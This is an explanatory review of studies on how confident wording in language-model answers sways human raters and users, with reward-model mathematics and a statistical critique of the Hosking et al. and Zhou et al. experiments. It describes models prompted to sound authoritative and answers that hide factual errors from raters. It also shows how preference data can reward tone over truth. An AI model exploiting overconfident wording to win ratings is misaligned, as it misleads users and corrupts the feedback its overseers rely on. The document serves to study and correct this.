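# Assertive wording as a confound in human judgments of factual accuracy

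## What does it mean for confident wording to confound a judgment of accuracy?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on human raters to mark model answers for errors, score them, or pick the better of two. The developers use these judgments to compare models and to train new ones. Many answers contain claims that a rater doesn't know to be true or false and has little time to look up, but the rater can always tell how confident the answer sounds. If more confident wording changes an answer's rating when its accuracy hasn't changed, the rating no longer measures accuracy alone. Researchers call such a feature of the wording a confound, and since 2023 several studies have tried to measure how strongly this one affects ratings.

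Take the question "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" The right answer is Port Vila. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, needed a wrong answer that looked plausible and used Luganville, the country's largest town apart from the capital. Here is that wrong answer in three wordings of the kind they studied:

- "I'm not sure, maybe it's Luganville."
- "It's Luganville."
- "I'm 100% certain it's Luganville."

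The first version contains a hedge, an expression of doubt, which Zhou and colleagues call a weakener. The last contains a strengthener, an expression of certainty. The middle version is a plain statement, with neither. Plain wording is not neutral, since in their experiments people relied on plain statements about as often as on strengthened ones.

Raters who look up the capital will mark all three versions wrong, but the rest have to judge by something else. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and machines express doubt, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) write that a listener's trust in a claim rests mainly on how reliable the source seems and how plausible the content is. People who turn to a model for information often lack the knowledge to judge plausibility, so they have to rely on their impression of the source, and tone is a large part of that impression.

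The sentences in the example make the same false claim, but they do not commit the speaker to it equally. "Maybe it's Luganville" is a statement about a possibility, and readers differ widely on what such statements mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean a probability of anywhere from 17% to 89%. A rater who is more lenient on the hedged version is therefore not clearly making a mistake. To measure the confound, researchers have to judge correctness by the claim alone (Luganville is the capital, or it isn't) and treat the speaker's degree of commitment as part of the wording.

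Assertiveness is how confidently an answer presents its claims, whether or not they are true. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from the model's internal certainty, the probability the model assigns to an output, which users normally cannot see. People agree broadly, but not closely, on how assertive a text is. When 14 coders scored texts from a pool of 800, individual coders' scores correlated with the average at around 0.7. Researchers now also use language models to score assertiveness. The scoring instructions in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) use a scale from 0 to 1 and place "This is certainly the case" above "This might be the case".

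Calibration, unlike assertiveness, is how closely a model's expressed confidence matches how often its claims are right. A well-calibrated model is correct on 45 of every 100 claims it makes with 45% confidence. Very assertive answers can be perfectly calibrated if the model is as reliable as it sounds.

### How raters record a judgment

The narrowest format is a yes or no for each type of error. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) lists ten types, two of which concern truth. A factuality error is a claim that is false about the world, whatever the request said. An inconsistency error, which other papers call a faithfulness error, misstates what the request or source text said. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a user wants a summary of an article that wrongly calls Luganville the capital of Vanuatu. A summary that repeats the mistake contains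 only a factuality error, while one that silently changes the name to Port Vila is correct about the capital but inconsistent with the article.

Hosking and colleagues told their raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings were a little over £13 an hour, so raters typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers against the whole list. With so little time, a rater might accept a confident paragraph as accurate.

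A broader format is the overall score, usually from 1 to 5. A separate group in the same study gave such scores by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining that they had sent the request themselves. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a typical scale, where 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and 1 means "incorrect or unhelpful". Because one number covers both truth and manner, nobody can tell from it which of them affected the score. Some datasets avoid this by scoring each answer separately on several qualities. Those described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) use five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

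The most important format for training is a choice between two answers to the same request. Interfaces often let raters say how strongly they prefer one, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or, in some early work, an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a record of which answer won, and a collection of these records is called preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternative and both may be wrong.

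These formats do not give interchangeable results. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores that raters gave to answers one at a time with scores given to answers in pairs, and the two disagreed about which answer was better in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to raters attending to different qualities in the two settings. So a finding about tone in one format is at best weak evidence about the others.

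### From choices to rewards

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to score answers. Its scores then serve as the target when developers train a language model, which learns to write answers that score well. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

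Here $x$ is the request, and $A$ and $B$ are two answers to it. $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater chooses $A$ over $B$. The reward $r(x,A)$ is the single number that the reward model gives to $A$ as an answer to $x$, and likewise for $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes the difference $z$ between the two rewards, which can be any number, into the range from 0 to 1; $e$ is the constant 2.718…

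If two answers have equal rewards, the probability that a rater chooses answer $A$ is 50%. It rises to 73% if $A$'s reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. In training, the developer adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}))$ over all pairs. A pair in which the chosen answer leads by 3 contributes only about 0.05 to the sum, while a pair in which it trails by 3 contributes about 3.05, so the adjustment concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. If raters choose $A$ in three comparisons out of four, the best fit puts $A$ ahead by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

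The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, so a reward on its own does not measure accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, accordingly calls the reward model a proxy trained from comparisons. The formula also has no term for correctness. The record of a choice does not include the reason for it, so a preference for confident wording can influence the rewards along with a preference for true answers.

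### Wording, correctness and rating

The confound involves three variables. Call the wording $W$, the correctness of the claim $C$ and the rating $R$. Wording confounds the rating if a change in $W$ changes $R$ while $C$ stays fixed. Written as an average over answers and raters, the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{assertive}, c) - R(\text{hedged}, c)\big]$$

where $R(w, c)$ is the rating that an answer would get with wording $w$ and correctness $c$. If a rating is supposed to measure accuracy, this should be zero both for true claims and for false ones. (Statisticians use "confounder" more strictly, for something that also varies together with the cause under study, here correctness. The literature on raters mostly doesn't insist on this.)

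Confident answers may score higher than hedged ones because they are right more often, so a gap in ratings doesn't show that the wording swayed the rater. Suppose 90 of 100 assertive answers are right, and 60 of 100 hedged answers are. A rater who knows every fact will accept 90 assertive answers and 60 hedged ones, a gap of 30 points that owes nothing to wording. A second rater who judges the hedged answers perfectly but accepts half of the false assertive ones will accept 95 and 60. The gap grows by only five points, although this rater has missed half of the errors in the assertive group. Telling the two raters apart requires comparing how often each accepts false assertive answers with how often they accept false hedged ones.

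This is why the correlation of 0.68 (where 1 is perfect) that Hosking and colleagues report between rated assertiveness and overall quality cannot settle the question. They acknowledge that its causal direction is hard to determine. Their form also asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, under the label "Persuasiveness", so a good answer may have scored high because its quality made it persuasive.

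*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for reward models. It defines the effect of an attribute as the expected change in score when that attribute changes and everything else about the answer stays the same. Pairs of answers that differ in only one attribute are hard to obtain. Putting fixed phrases in front of a fixed claim, as with Luganville, comes close but suits only short answers. A researcher can ask a language model to rewrite a longer answer in a different tone, but the model will also fix typos, tidy the formatting or change the length. *RATE* therefore compares the rewritten answer with a second rewrite that restores the original tone, so that both texts have been tidied in the same way and the effect of the tidying on the score cancels out.

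The side effects cancel only if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. That assumption is reasonable for typos but doubtful for assertiveness, because adding hedges tends to lengthen a text and removing them tends to shorten it. The hedged version therefore tends to be longer whichever way the rewrite goes, so the difference in length does not cancel.

### Accuracy, missed errors and preference

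Studies of confident wording measure three different outcomes, and writers often quote a result about one as if it were about another.

Judged accuracy is how likely a rater thinks an answer is to be right. Researchers use questions with known answers, such as capital cities, so that they can hold correctness fixed and see whether a rise in belief moved people towards the truth or away from it. Confident wording can raise belief in a wrong answer without making a rater miss the error. If it raises a rater's belief that Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu from 20% to 35%, the rater will probably still mark that answer wrong.

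To show that raters miss errors, a researcher has to know which errors the answers contain. If the errors were not planted, finding them in a long answer takes careful checking by someone with more time or knowledge than the ordinary rater. The detection gap is the error rate that ordinary raters report minus the rate that these expert checkers find. If raters report factuality errors in 5% of answers and the checkers find them in 20%, the gap is −15 percentage points. A negative gap means that raters are missing errors. A wider gap for assertive answers than for cautious ones would suggest that tone affects raters' judgments. Because the measure compares totals, raters who overlook ten real errors and flag ten imaginary ones would show no gap. The measure also depends on how reliable the checkers are. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the checkers were the authors themselves, who describe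 their ratings as useful but not strictly unbiased.

A rater's preference between two answers is a fact about the rater, so there is no correct choice to check it against. This makes preference data easy to analyse in bulk but limits what the data can show about accuracy. A rater who picks the more confident of two correct answers has missed no error and may just like clear prose. A rater shown two wrong answers could spot both errors and still have to choose one. Whether wording counts as a confound depends on what the developer wanted the choice to measure. Tone is a legitimate part of the result if the developer wanted to know which answer people enjoy reading, but it becomes a confound when the developer treats the preferred answer as the more accurate one.

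### What travels with assertiveness

Length, fluency and complexity often change along with assertiveness, and each could independently sway a rater. Fluency is correct grammar and spelling. Complexity is the difficulty of the words and sentences, which researchers estimate with reading-grade formulas or by asking people. These properties can also vary separately from assertiveness. For example, "It's Luganville" is short, simple and fully assertive, while "One might conjecture that the archipelago's administrative seat is situated in Luganville" is complex, fluent and hedged.

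In real model output, assertiveness, complexity and length tend to vary together. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write more or less assertively, and separately to write in more or less complex language. Raters tended to see the simply worded answers as less assertive, and the less assertive answers as simpler. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong, and raters in the same project preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. A low score for a cautious answer could therefore reflect its tone, its length or its simple wording.

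Even the Vanuatu example has this problem. The hedged version is longer than the plain one, so the two differ in both length and expressed doubt. The strengthened version is close in length to the hedged one, so comparing those two better separates the effect of confidence from that of length.

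## Do raters miss more factual errors in assertive answers?

Raters probably do miss more factual errors in assertive answers, but the evidence comes mostly from one small experiment. Hosking and colleagues (posted September 2023, accepted at ICLR 2024) had language models answer requests in a cautious or an authoritative tone and asked ordinary raters to mark the errors. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. They found the most factual errors in the authoritative answers, where raters had reported the fewest.

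### The experiment

The requests came from three datasets: news articles to summarize, Amazon product specifications to turn into sales descriptions, and how-to questions from WikiHow, such as how to make sloe gin. Hosking and colleagues gave them to five models available in 2023: Llama 2 13B Chat from Meta, Falcon 40B Instruct, MPT 30B Instruct, and two sizes of Command from Cohere, where two of the three authors worked.

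To vary the tone, the authors gave the models an extra instruction that raters could not see. The cautious version asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, as if the model didn't know the topic. The authoritative version asked the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. The authors chose these wordings by trial and error to change the tone noticeably without spoiling the answers too much. Baseline answers had no style instruction, and two further instructions varied the complexity of the language. The models produced 1,500 outputs, or 300 per condition if the authors divided them evenly.

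Three groups of raters judged the outputs. One group marked each answer yes or no for seven types of error, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and the third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. No rater could do more than one of these tasks, so the questions about tone could not influence the raters looking for errors.

All the raters came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies. They were native English speakers with a 100% approval rate for earlier work on the site. Hosking (2024) adds in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, an article on Prolific's own website, that they lived in the UK or the US and had completed at least 100 studies. By design, they needed no special knowledge. But the form told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so in principle they could catch an error however confidently it was worded.

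An instruction to sound authoritative might also change how many errors a model makes, in which case a change in the errors raters report could simply reflect a change in the answers. The authors therefore checked 300 of the outputs themselves and used these "expert" ratings to estimate the true error rates. "Expert" here refers to the care they took rather than to specialist knowledge of every topic, since the topics included sloe gin, Amazon products and the news.

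### Fewer reports, more errors

The table shows the results for factuality errors, excluding answers in which the model refused the request. The first three columns of numbers are published figures, and the last column is calculated from them. The published gaps differ slightly from the results of subtraction because of rounding.

| Instruction to the model | Rate reported by raters | Rate found by experts | Detection gap, in points | Raters' rate as a share of experts' rate |
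|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | −5.4 | 57% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | −16.1 | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | −22.3 | 9% |

Hosking and colleagues conclude that raters trust assertive answers more and are less likely to spot errors in them. They found the same pattern, but weaker, for inconsistency errors. The instructions about complexity hardly changed how many factuality errors raters reported.

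The gap is about 17 points wider for authoritative answers than for cautious ones, but tone may not explain all of that difference. Twelve of the 17 points come from the experts finding more errors, and only five come from raters reporting fewer. Raters who miss a fixed share of errors will miss more when there are more errors. If raters always reported 21% of the true rate, as they did for the baseline answers, the gap would be 9.9 points for cautious answers and 19.4 for authoritative ones. More than half of the widening would therefore appear even if tone did not bias the raters.

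The better evidence is that raters reported errors in fewer of the authoritative answers than the cautious ones, even though more of the authoritative answers contained errors. If raters had caught a constant 21% of errors, they would have reported them in 2.6% of the cautious answers and 5.2% of the authoritative ones. They reported them in 7.1% and 2.2%, respectively.

A little algebra shows why this is hard to explain without some effect of the instruction. Let $e$ be the share of answers that contain a factuality error, $s$ the share of those answers that raters flag, and $f$ the share of error-free answers that they flag by mistake. The rate that raters report is then

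$$R = s\,e + f\,(1-e)$$

If raters flag bad answers more often than good ones ($s > f$), and $s$ and $f$ stay the same, $R$ rises when $e$ rises. But $e$ rose from 12.5% to 24.6% while $R$ fell from 7.1% to 2.2%, so $s$, $f$, or both must have differed between the cautious and the authoritative answers.

### Missed errors or false alarms?

It matters which of the two changed, but the published totals don't show this. The shares in the table's last column are not detection rates, because the paper does not match the raters' flags with the experts' flags answer by answer, and the raters' rate includes false alarms.

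Raters caught at most 9% of the errors in the authoritative answers and at most 57% in the cautious ones. Those figures assume that every flag was right, and the true figure for the cautious answers could be much lower. If raters caught 9% of the errors in both groups, the published rates would mean that they wrongly flagged about 7% of the correct cautious answers and none of the correct authoritative ones. In that case, the cautious tone would have made raters suspicious of correct answers, and the authoritative tone wouldn't have hidden any errors that a cautious tone would have revealed.

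Either way, the ratings would mislead a developer who used them to compare the accuracy of two models. But only a change in $s$ would mean that raters miss more errors in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues write as if this is what happened. They may well be right, but a rise in false alarms is also plausible, since raters in their earlier experiment reported extra factuality errors in answers that were only off topic. They released their code and data, so someone could try to match the flags and find out.

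The way ratings were combined probably also makes the contrast look sharper than it was for individual raters. In the first experiment, four raters judged each output and the majority verdict counted, with a tie recorded as half an error. The paper describes the setup of the tone experiment as similar. If each rater independently flags a bad answer with probability $p$, this rule records an error with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. When $p$ is 30%, the result is about 22%, so the group misses more errors than its individual members do. Assuming no false alarms, recorded shares of 57%, 21% and 9% correspond to individual raters who flag about 55%, 30% and 18% of the errors. The individual rate still falls by a factor of about three, compared with about six for the recorded shares.

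### How precise are the numbers?

The published table gives no margins of error, but rough ones can be worked out from the percentages. The expert rates fit 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 authoritative answers. These inferred counts are consistent with a starting sample of 60 answers per condition, with refusals removed.

The experts checked so few answers that the error rates they found are uncertain. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, is about 6% to 25% for the cautious answers and about 15% to 37% for the authoritative ones. These ranges overlap, so the sample doesn't firmly establish that the authoritative answers contained more errors.

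The raters' percentages don't correspond to any whole or half number of answers out of 48, 59 or 57, so they probably come from the full set of outputs. That makes them more precise, though raters still reported errors in few answers. If there were 300 outputs per condition before refusals were removed, raters reported errors in about 16 cautious answers, 12 or 13 baseline answers and 6 or 7 authoritative ones. The cautious and authoritative rates differ by 4.9 points, plus or minus about 4.

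Combining these uncertainties gives the following margins for the changes in the gap:

| Comparison | Widening of the gap, in points | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious to authoritative | 17 | ±15 |
| Cautious to baseline | 11 | ±14 |
| Baseline to authoritative | 6 | ±15 |

Only the difference between cautious and authoritative answers has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The ratio of the raters' rate to the experts' rate shows the same pattern. It is about six times as high for cautious answers as for authoritative ones, with an interval from roughly 2 to 22. Between baseline and authoritative answers, the ratio differs by a factor of about 2.4, but the interval includes no difference.

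This limits what the study can show about models in normal use. A developer would mostly want to know whether raters miss more errors when a model sounds more confident than usual. The relevant comparison, between baseline and authoritative answers, is too imprecise to answer this question. The clear result depends on the cautious answers, which came from an unusual instruction to act ignorant and defensive.

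Sampling error still cannot easily explain why the reports fell. If raters had been equally good at finding errors in both groups, with few false alarms, the cautious answers would have needed about three times as many errors as the authoritative ones to produce the reported rates of 7.1% and 2.2%. The experts found half as many errors in the cautious answers as in the authoritative ones. Even at the ends of the two intervals that most favour sampling error as an explanation, 25% for cautious answers and 15% for authoritative ones, the ratio is below two.

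All these margins are probably somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if the answers and ratings were independent of each other. The same five models wrote all the answers, and one person could take part up to 200 times, so a few unusually trusting or suspicious raters could affect many ratings. Cutting the margin on the main comparison from 15 points to 5 would take about nine times as many expert checks, or around 500 answers per condition.

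### Did the instructions change only the tone?

The answers clearly differed in more than tone, as the paper's extracts from the larger Command model's answers to the sloe gin question show. The baseline answer is a recipe that describes sloes as "prune plums", though they are the fruit of the blackthorn, a different species. The cautious answer opens with "I don't know much about making sloe gin" and explains how to make ordinary gin instead. The authoritative answer is another sloe gin recipe, with different ingredients and a different method. A rater who flagged one of these answers and not another might have been reacting to the tone, but might also have been reacting to the content.

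Hosking grants that asking a model to be more assertive might lead to better answers with fewer errors, and gives this as the reason for collecting expert ratings. Those ratings adjust for the number of errors, but not for how hard the errors are to find. An authoritative recipe might get a quantity wrong that takes ten minutes to look up, while a cautious answer might make one vague claim that any cook would recognize as false. Raters would then miss more errors in the authoritative answers because of what those answers claimed.

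The paper attributes the low number of errors experts found in cautious answers to those answers being short, but length also seems to affect how readily raters suspect errors. In the first experiment, which used 900 outputs without any instructions about tone, raters reported more factuality errors in both short and long answers than in medium-length ones. Some of the extra errors raters reported in cautious answers could therefore be a reaction to how short those answers were.

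The cautious instruction also made the models refuse far more often, in 24% of cases compared with 3.5% at baseline. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main results because raters find it hard to judge them for other errors. That is reasonable, but if some models refused more than others, or refused mostly on difficult questions, the remaining cautious answers come from a different mix of models and questions than the authoritative ones. Hosking and colleagues also publish results with the refusals included, and report that the conclusions do not change much. This deals with the worry that the exclusion created the effect, but it doesn't make the groups comparable, because a refusal contains few facts to check.

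The mix of tasks creates a further problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. An instruction to be persuasive is likely to affect a news summary and an advertisement differently. A "persuasive" product description may well include boasts, which raters may see as normal advertising but a strict checker would count as false claims. Wikipedia is also little help in checking the features of a particular Amazon product. The main table of error rates combines the three kinds of task, so there could be a large effect in one and none in the others.

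The raters' scores for tone moved in the direction the instructions were meant to produce. But the question they answered also covered persuasiveness, so the cautious reply about gin could have scored low just for being unhelpful. A sentiment classifier, which rates how positive or negative a text is, also served as a rough stand-in for assertiveness. It was trained on Twitter posts, and a positive answer isn't necessarily a confident one.

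The paper also reports that when all the outputs were sorted by their rated assertiveness, ignoring the instructions, raters still reported fewer errors in the more assertive ones. It treats this as confirmation that the effect doesn't depend on how the tone was produced, but the confirmation is weak, because a rater who sees that an answer is wrong will probably also find it less persuasive. One group rated tone and another marked errors, but both read the same answers and could notice the same faults. The comparison also uses only the raters' reports, so it cannot show whether the errors were really there.

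### How good were the checkers?

Hosking and his co-authors used their own ratings as a stand-in for the truth, so any bias in those ratings also biases the gap. They expected assertive answers to fool people, and they don't describe any attempt to hide from themselves which instruction had produced an answer. Hiding it would have been difficult anyway, since an answer's tone hints at the instruction. If they searched harder for errors in the assertive answers, the published gap for those answers is too wide. But the assertive tone may also have led them to miss errors, as it did the raters, in which case the true gap is wider than the published one.

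In his article, Hosking defends using the authors as checkers. He concedes that they are human too, but says they took the time to check carefully because they "had a vested interest in the study". This is a good argument that they were diligent, but a weaker one that they were neutral.

Other researchers have also done this work themselves, for lack of a better option. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a recheck of 500 summaries that an existing dataset had labelled consistent with their source texts. A language model suggested possible errors, which the researchers confirmed or rejected, and they found inconsistencies in 128 summaries. Two checkers separately reviewed 150 of the examples and agreed on 88%. Hosking and his co-authors report no such figure for their own ratings, so it is unclear how many of the 32 factuality errors they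 marked in the three tone conditions a second checker would have confirmed. The ordinary raters in their first experiment agreed less on factuality than on any other type of error.

Poor work by the raters could also explain the low rates they reported. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of online raters passed an attention check meant to be easy, despite screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing. The paper concludes that such raters are unsuitable for judging long texts when the judgment may be subjective. The raters in the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues did much better on a comparable check, rating an answer to the wrong question below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time.

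So most raters in that experiment were reading the answers. But it takes a few seconds to notice that an answer is about the wrong subject, and much longer to look up a claim. The paper doesn't report how often raters looked anything up. If they seldom did, the result shows how tone affects people who judge by reading alone, and better pay or training might reduce the effect. The paper suggests trained and better-motivated raters as a partial remedy but doesn't test this.

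### A later test with fixed content

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The gap depends on the models as well as the raters, and newer models may make fewer errors, or errors that are harder to spot. The percentages from 2023 are therefore not a reliable guide to current models.

The closest later study avoids the main weakness of the earlier one by changing only the words that express certainty. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people in the US an image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, had written the original reasoning. In some cases the researchers then left out a necessary step, introduced a contradiction, or added a detail that appeared in neither the image nor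 the text, so they knew where these errors were.

Each piece of reasoning also appeared in one of three tones, chosen at random. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one "definitely" and "without doubt". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. Each person saw one example and answered a yes-or-no question about whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

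| Tone | Share of people who reported an error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 44.0–56.8% |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 40.9–53.2% |
| Confident | 40.5% | 34.6–46.7% |

The effect goes in the same direction as in the earlier study, and random assignment makes it much easier to attribute to tone. Park and colleagues also found that, after controlling for the type of error and the difficulty of each situation, confident wording reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording (calculated from the published coefficient). The overall effect of tone was statistically significant. However, people did not say they trusted or agreed with the model more when it sounded confident.

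Like the earlier gaps, these percentages seem to include people who saw reasoning with no error in it, so a lower figure could partly reflect fewer false alarms. But false alarms can hardly explain the whole ten-point drop. If people who saw flawless reasoning made up about a quarter of the sample, the share of them reporting an error would have to be some 40 points lower under the confident tone than under the hedged one to produce the drop alone. That is implausible, since only 15.5% of them reported an error on average. It is much more likely that confident wording also made some people miss real errors. The study reports that the drop was largest for missing steps.

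The same study found stronger evidence that false alarms follow a reader's general impression. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of people reported an error if the verdict matched the dataset's moral label, and 27% did if it contradicted the label. People seem to have treated a conclusion they disliked as a sign of faulty reasoning. If they treat hesitation the same way, false alarms could explain part of the high error rate that raters reported for cautious answers in 2023.

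The effect of tone is smaller here. Reports of errors fell by about a fifth between the hedged and confident versions. In the 2023 experiment, they fell by more than two thirds between the cautious and authoritative answers, even though experts found more errors in the authoritative ones. Part of the difference probably comes from the 2023 instructions, which changed the content and length of the answers as well as their tone. The tasks were also very different. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented object in a moral scenario from the text alone, but they can't spot a false claim about the world that way if they don't know the subject, so tone might matter more for such claims. Park and colleagues did not test that kind of error.

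## Does confident wording raise judged accuracy when the content stays the same?

Confident wording raises judged accuracy, at least among people who don't already know the answer. Since 2024, several research teams have kept an answer fixed, or left it out, and changed only the words that express confidence. People trusted the confident versions more. The effect was very large in a trivia game where people had little besides the wording to judge by, and smaller in a puzzle task where they could also weigh the content.

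Changing only the marker of confidence makes it much easier to identify what causes a difference in judged accuracy. The instructions in Hosking's experiment changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, whereas "I'm not sure, maybe it's Luganville" and "I'm 100% certain it's Luganville" contain the same error, which readers can find with the same search. If researchers randomly assign readers to the two versions, the groups are alike on average, so a difference in their judgments that is too large for chance must come from the marker. But the method suits only short answers, and a stock phrase at the start of a sentence is probably more noticeable than doubt scattered over several paragraphs.

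In most of these experiments, people rated how likely an answer was to be right or said whether they would rely on it. The results are therefore good evidence about judged accuracy but only indirect evidence about missed errors.

### A trivia game without the answers

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by leaving out the answers. They asked 25 people in the US to imagine a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about capital cities, drawn from those that players of the quiz site Sporcle find hardest, with only the opening words of Marvin's replies, such as "I think it's…". For each question, participants chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look up the correct one later.

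They relied on 89% of the replies that opened with a strengthener, 86% of the plain ones and about 10% of the hedged ones. Individual phrases, all adapted from the output of real models, fell along a scale:

| Opening words | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
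| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. But 17 people relied on "likely" and only six on "probable", which means much the same. People seem to respond to how a phrase sounds as well as to the probability it conveys.

The result for plain statements matters most in practice, because it means that a model can get the benefit of confident wording by leaving out the hedge, without claiming certainty. Consistent with this, a later study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), found that people rated the apparent confidence of a model's ordinary messages during a puzzle at 85.5 out of 100. When the researchers replayed the puzzle's instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and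 GPT-5.5, each model gave a general hedge on fewer than 1% of turns. If models behave similarly elsewhere, most of their answers are plain statements that readers take as confident.

The trivia figures are probably close to an upper limit on the effect of wording. Participants had no answer to judge, so they could only compare phrases, and they did so 106 times in a row. Choosing to look an answer up also took no effort, since they never had to do it.

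### Full answers and a score

Zhou and colleagues then ran a version with complete answers and recruited 25 new people for each of three settings. Participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether their decision had been good. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of the answers were wrong. The score did not affect their pay.

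In the calibrated setting, Marvin used strengtheners for correct answers and hedges for wrong ones. Participants relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones even in the early rounds, and made the right decision 97% of the time overall. The 97% may be too high, because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, and people who ignored the wording would also have scored low.

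In the overconfident setting, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but carried strengtheners, as in "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville". People relied on these answers 73% of the time. They relied on roughly 85% of the correct confident answers, an estimate based on the published figures, which show that they relied on 81% of all 15 confident answers in those rounds, about ten of which were correct. The 12-point gap suggests that participants knew a little themselves or learned something from the feedback, but mostly relied on the wording. In the calibrated setting, where the same kind of wrong answer carried a hedge, people relied on it 7% of the time in the early rounds. This large difference is not purely an effect of tone, because participants were also learning from the feedback that hedged answers were wrong.

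After the first 20 rounds, Marvin's wording matched its accuracy again, but people who had met the overconfident version still did worse. They made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones. A third group, which started with an underconfident Marvin that hedged some correct answers, rose from 66% to 98%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people struggle to revise their view of an overconfident model. Every confident answer in the later rounds was correct, so participants could only go wrong by doubting a confident answer or trusting a hedged one. The later results therefore show that wording had become less useful to them as a guide, not that they kept believing confident errors.

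The paper also reports that this group trusted hedged answers more than the control group did (9% vs. 3%). But elsewhere it gives the control group's rate as about 10%, so this finding is doubtful.

### The same people in two languages

Results from a trivia game in English might mostly reflect how Americans talk. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated the version of the game without answers with people who spoke both English and French, German or Japanese at an advanced level. There were 45 people for each language pair. Everyone answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, so the researchers could compare the same person's reactions in both.

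In all four languages, people relied on strong expressions of certainty (strengtheners) more than on weak or moderate ones, at rates of 66% in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English rate is well below the 89% in the earlier study, which had different participants and a different set of phrases, so the exact percentages don't carry over from one experiment to the next. Both studies found high reliance on plain statements, and Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on these even more than on strengtheners.

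The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. The paper's explanation is that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them. The choice of phrases may also have contributed. One phrase that the researchers' Japanese coders classed as weak translates as "I think it's X", which was not a strong hedge in English, since 44% of people relied on it in the earlier trivia game.

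To estimate the danger to users, Rathi and colleagues multiply the rate at which people rely on strengtheners by the rate at which a model's strengthened answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this is 66% of 11%, or about 7.5%, in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on a confident answer equally often whether it is right or wrong. That is nearly true for obscure capitals, judging by the estimate of 85% against 73%, but the calculation would overstate the danger on subjects people know well.

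### Belief as a percentage

A yes-or-no choice can make a small change in belief look very large. Suppose a player in the scored trivia game thinks an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Relying on it then earns, on average,

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

points, while looking it up earns zero. A player who wants a high score should therefore rely on the answer whenever $p$ is above one half. If a hedge lowers everyone's belief from 55% to 45%, reliance drops from 100% to zero. To find out how far wording changes belief itself, researchers have to ask people for a probability.

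Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people in the US in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned internally to its answer, which participants could not see.

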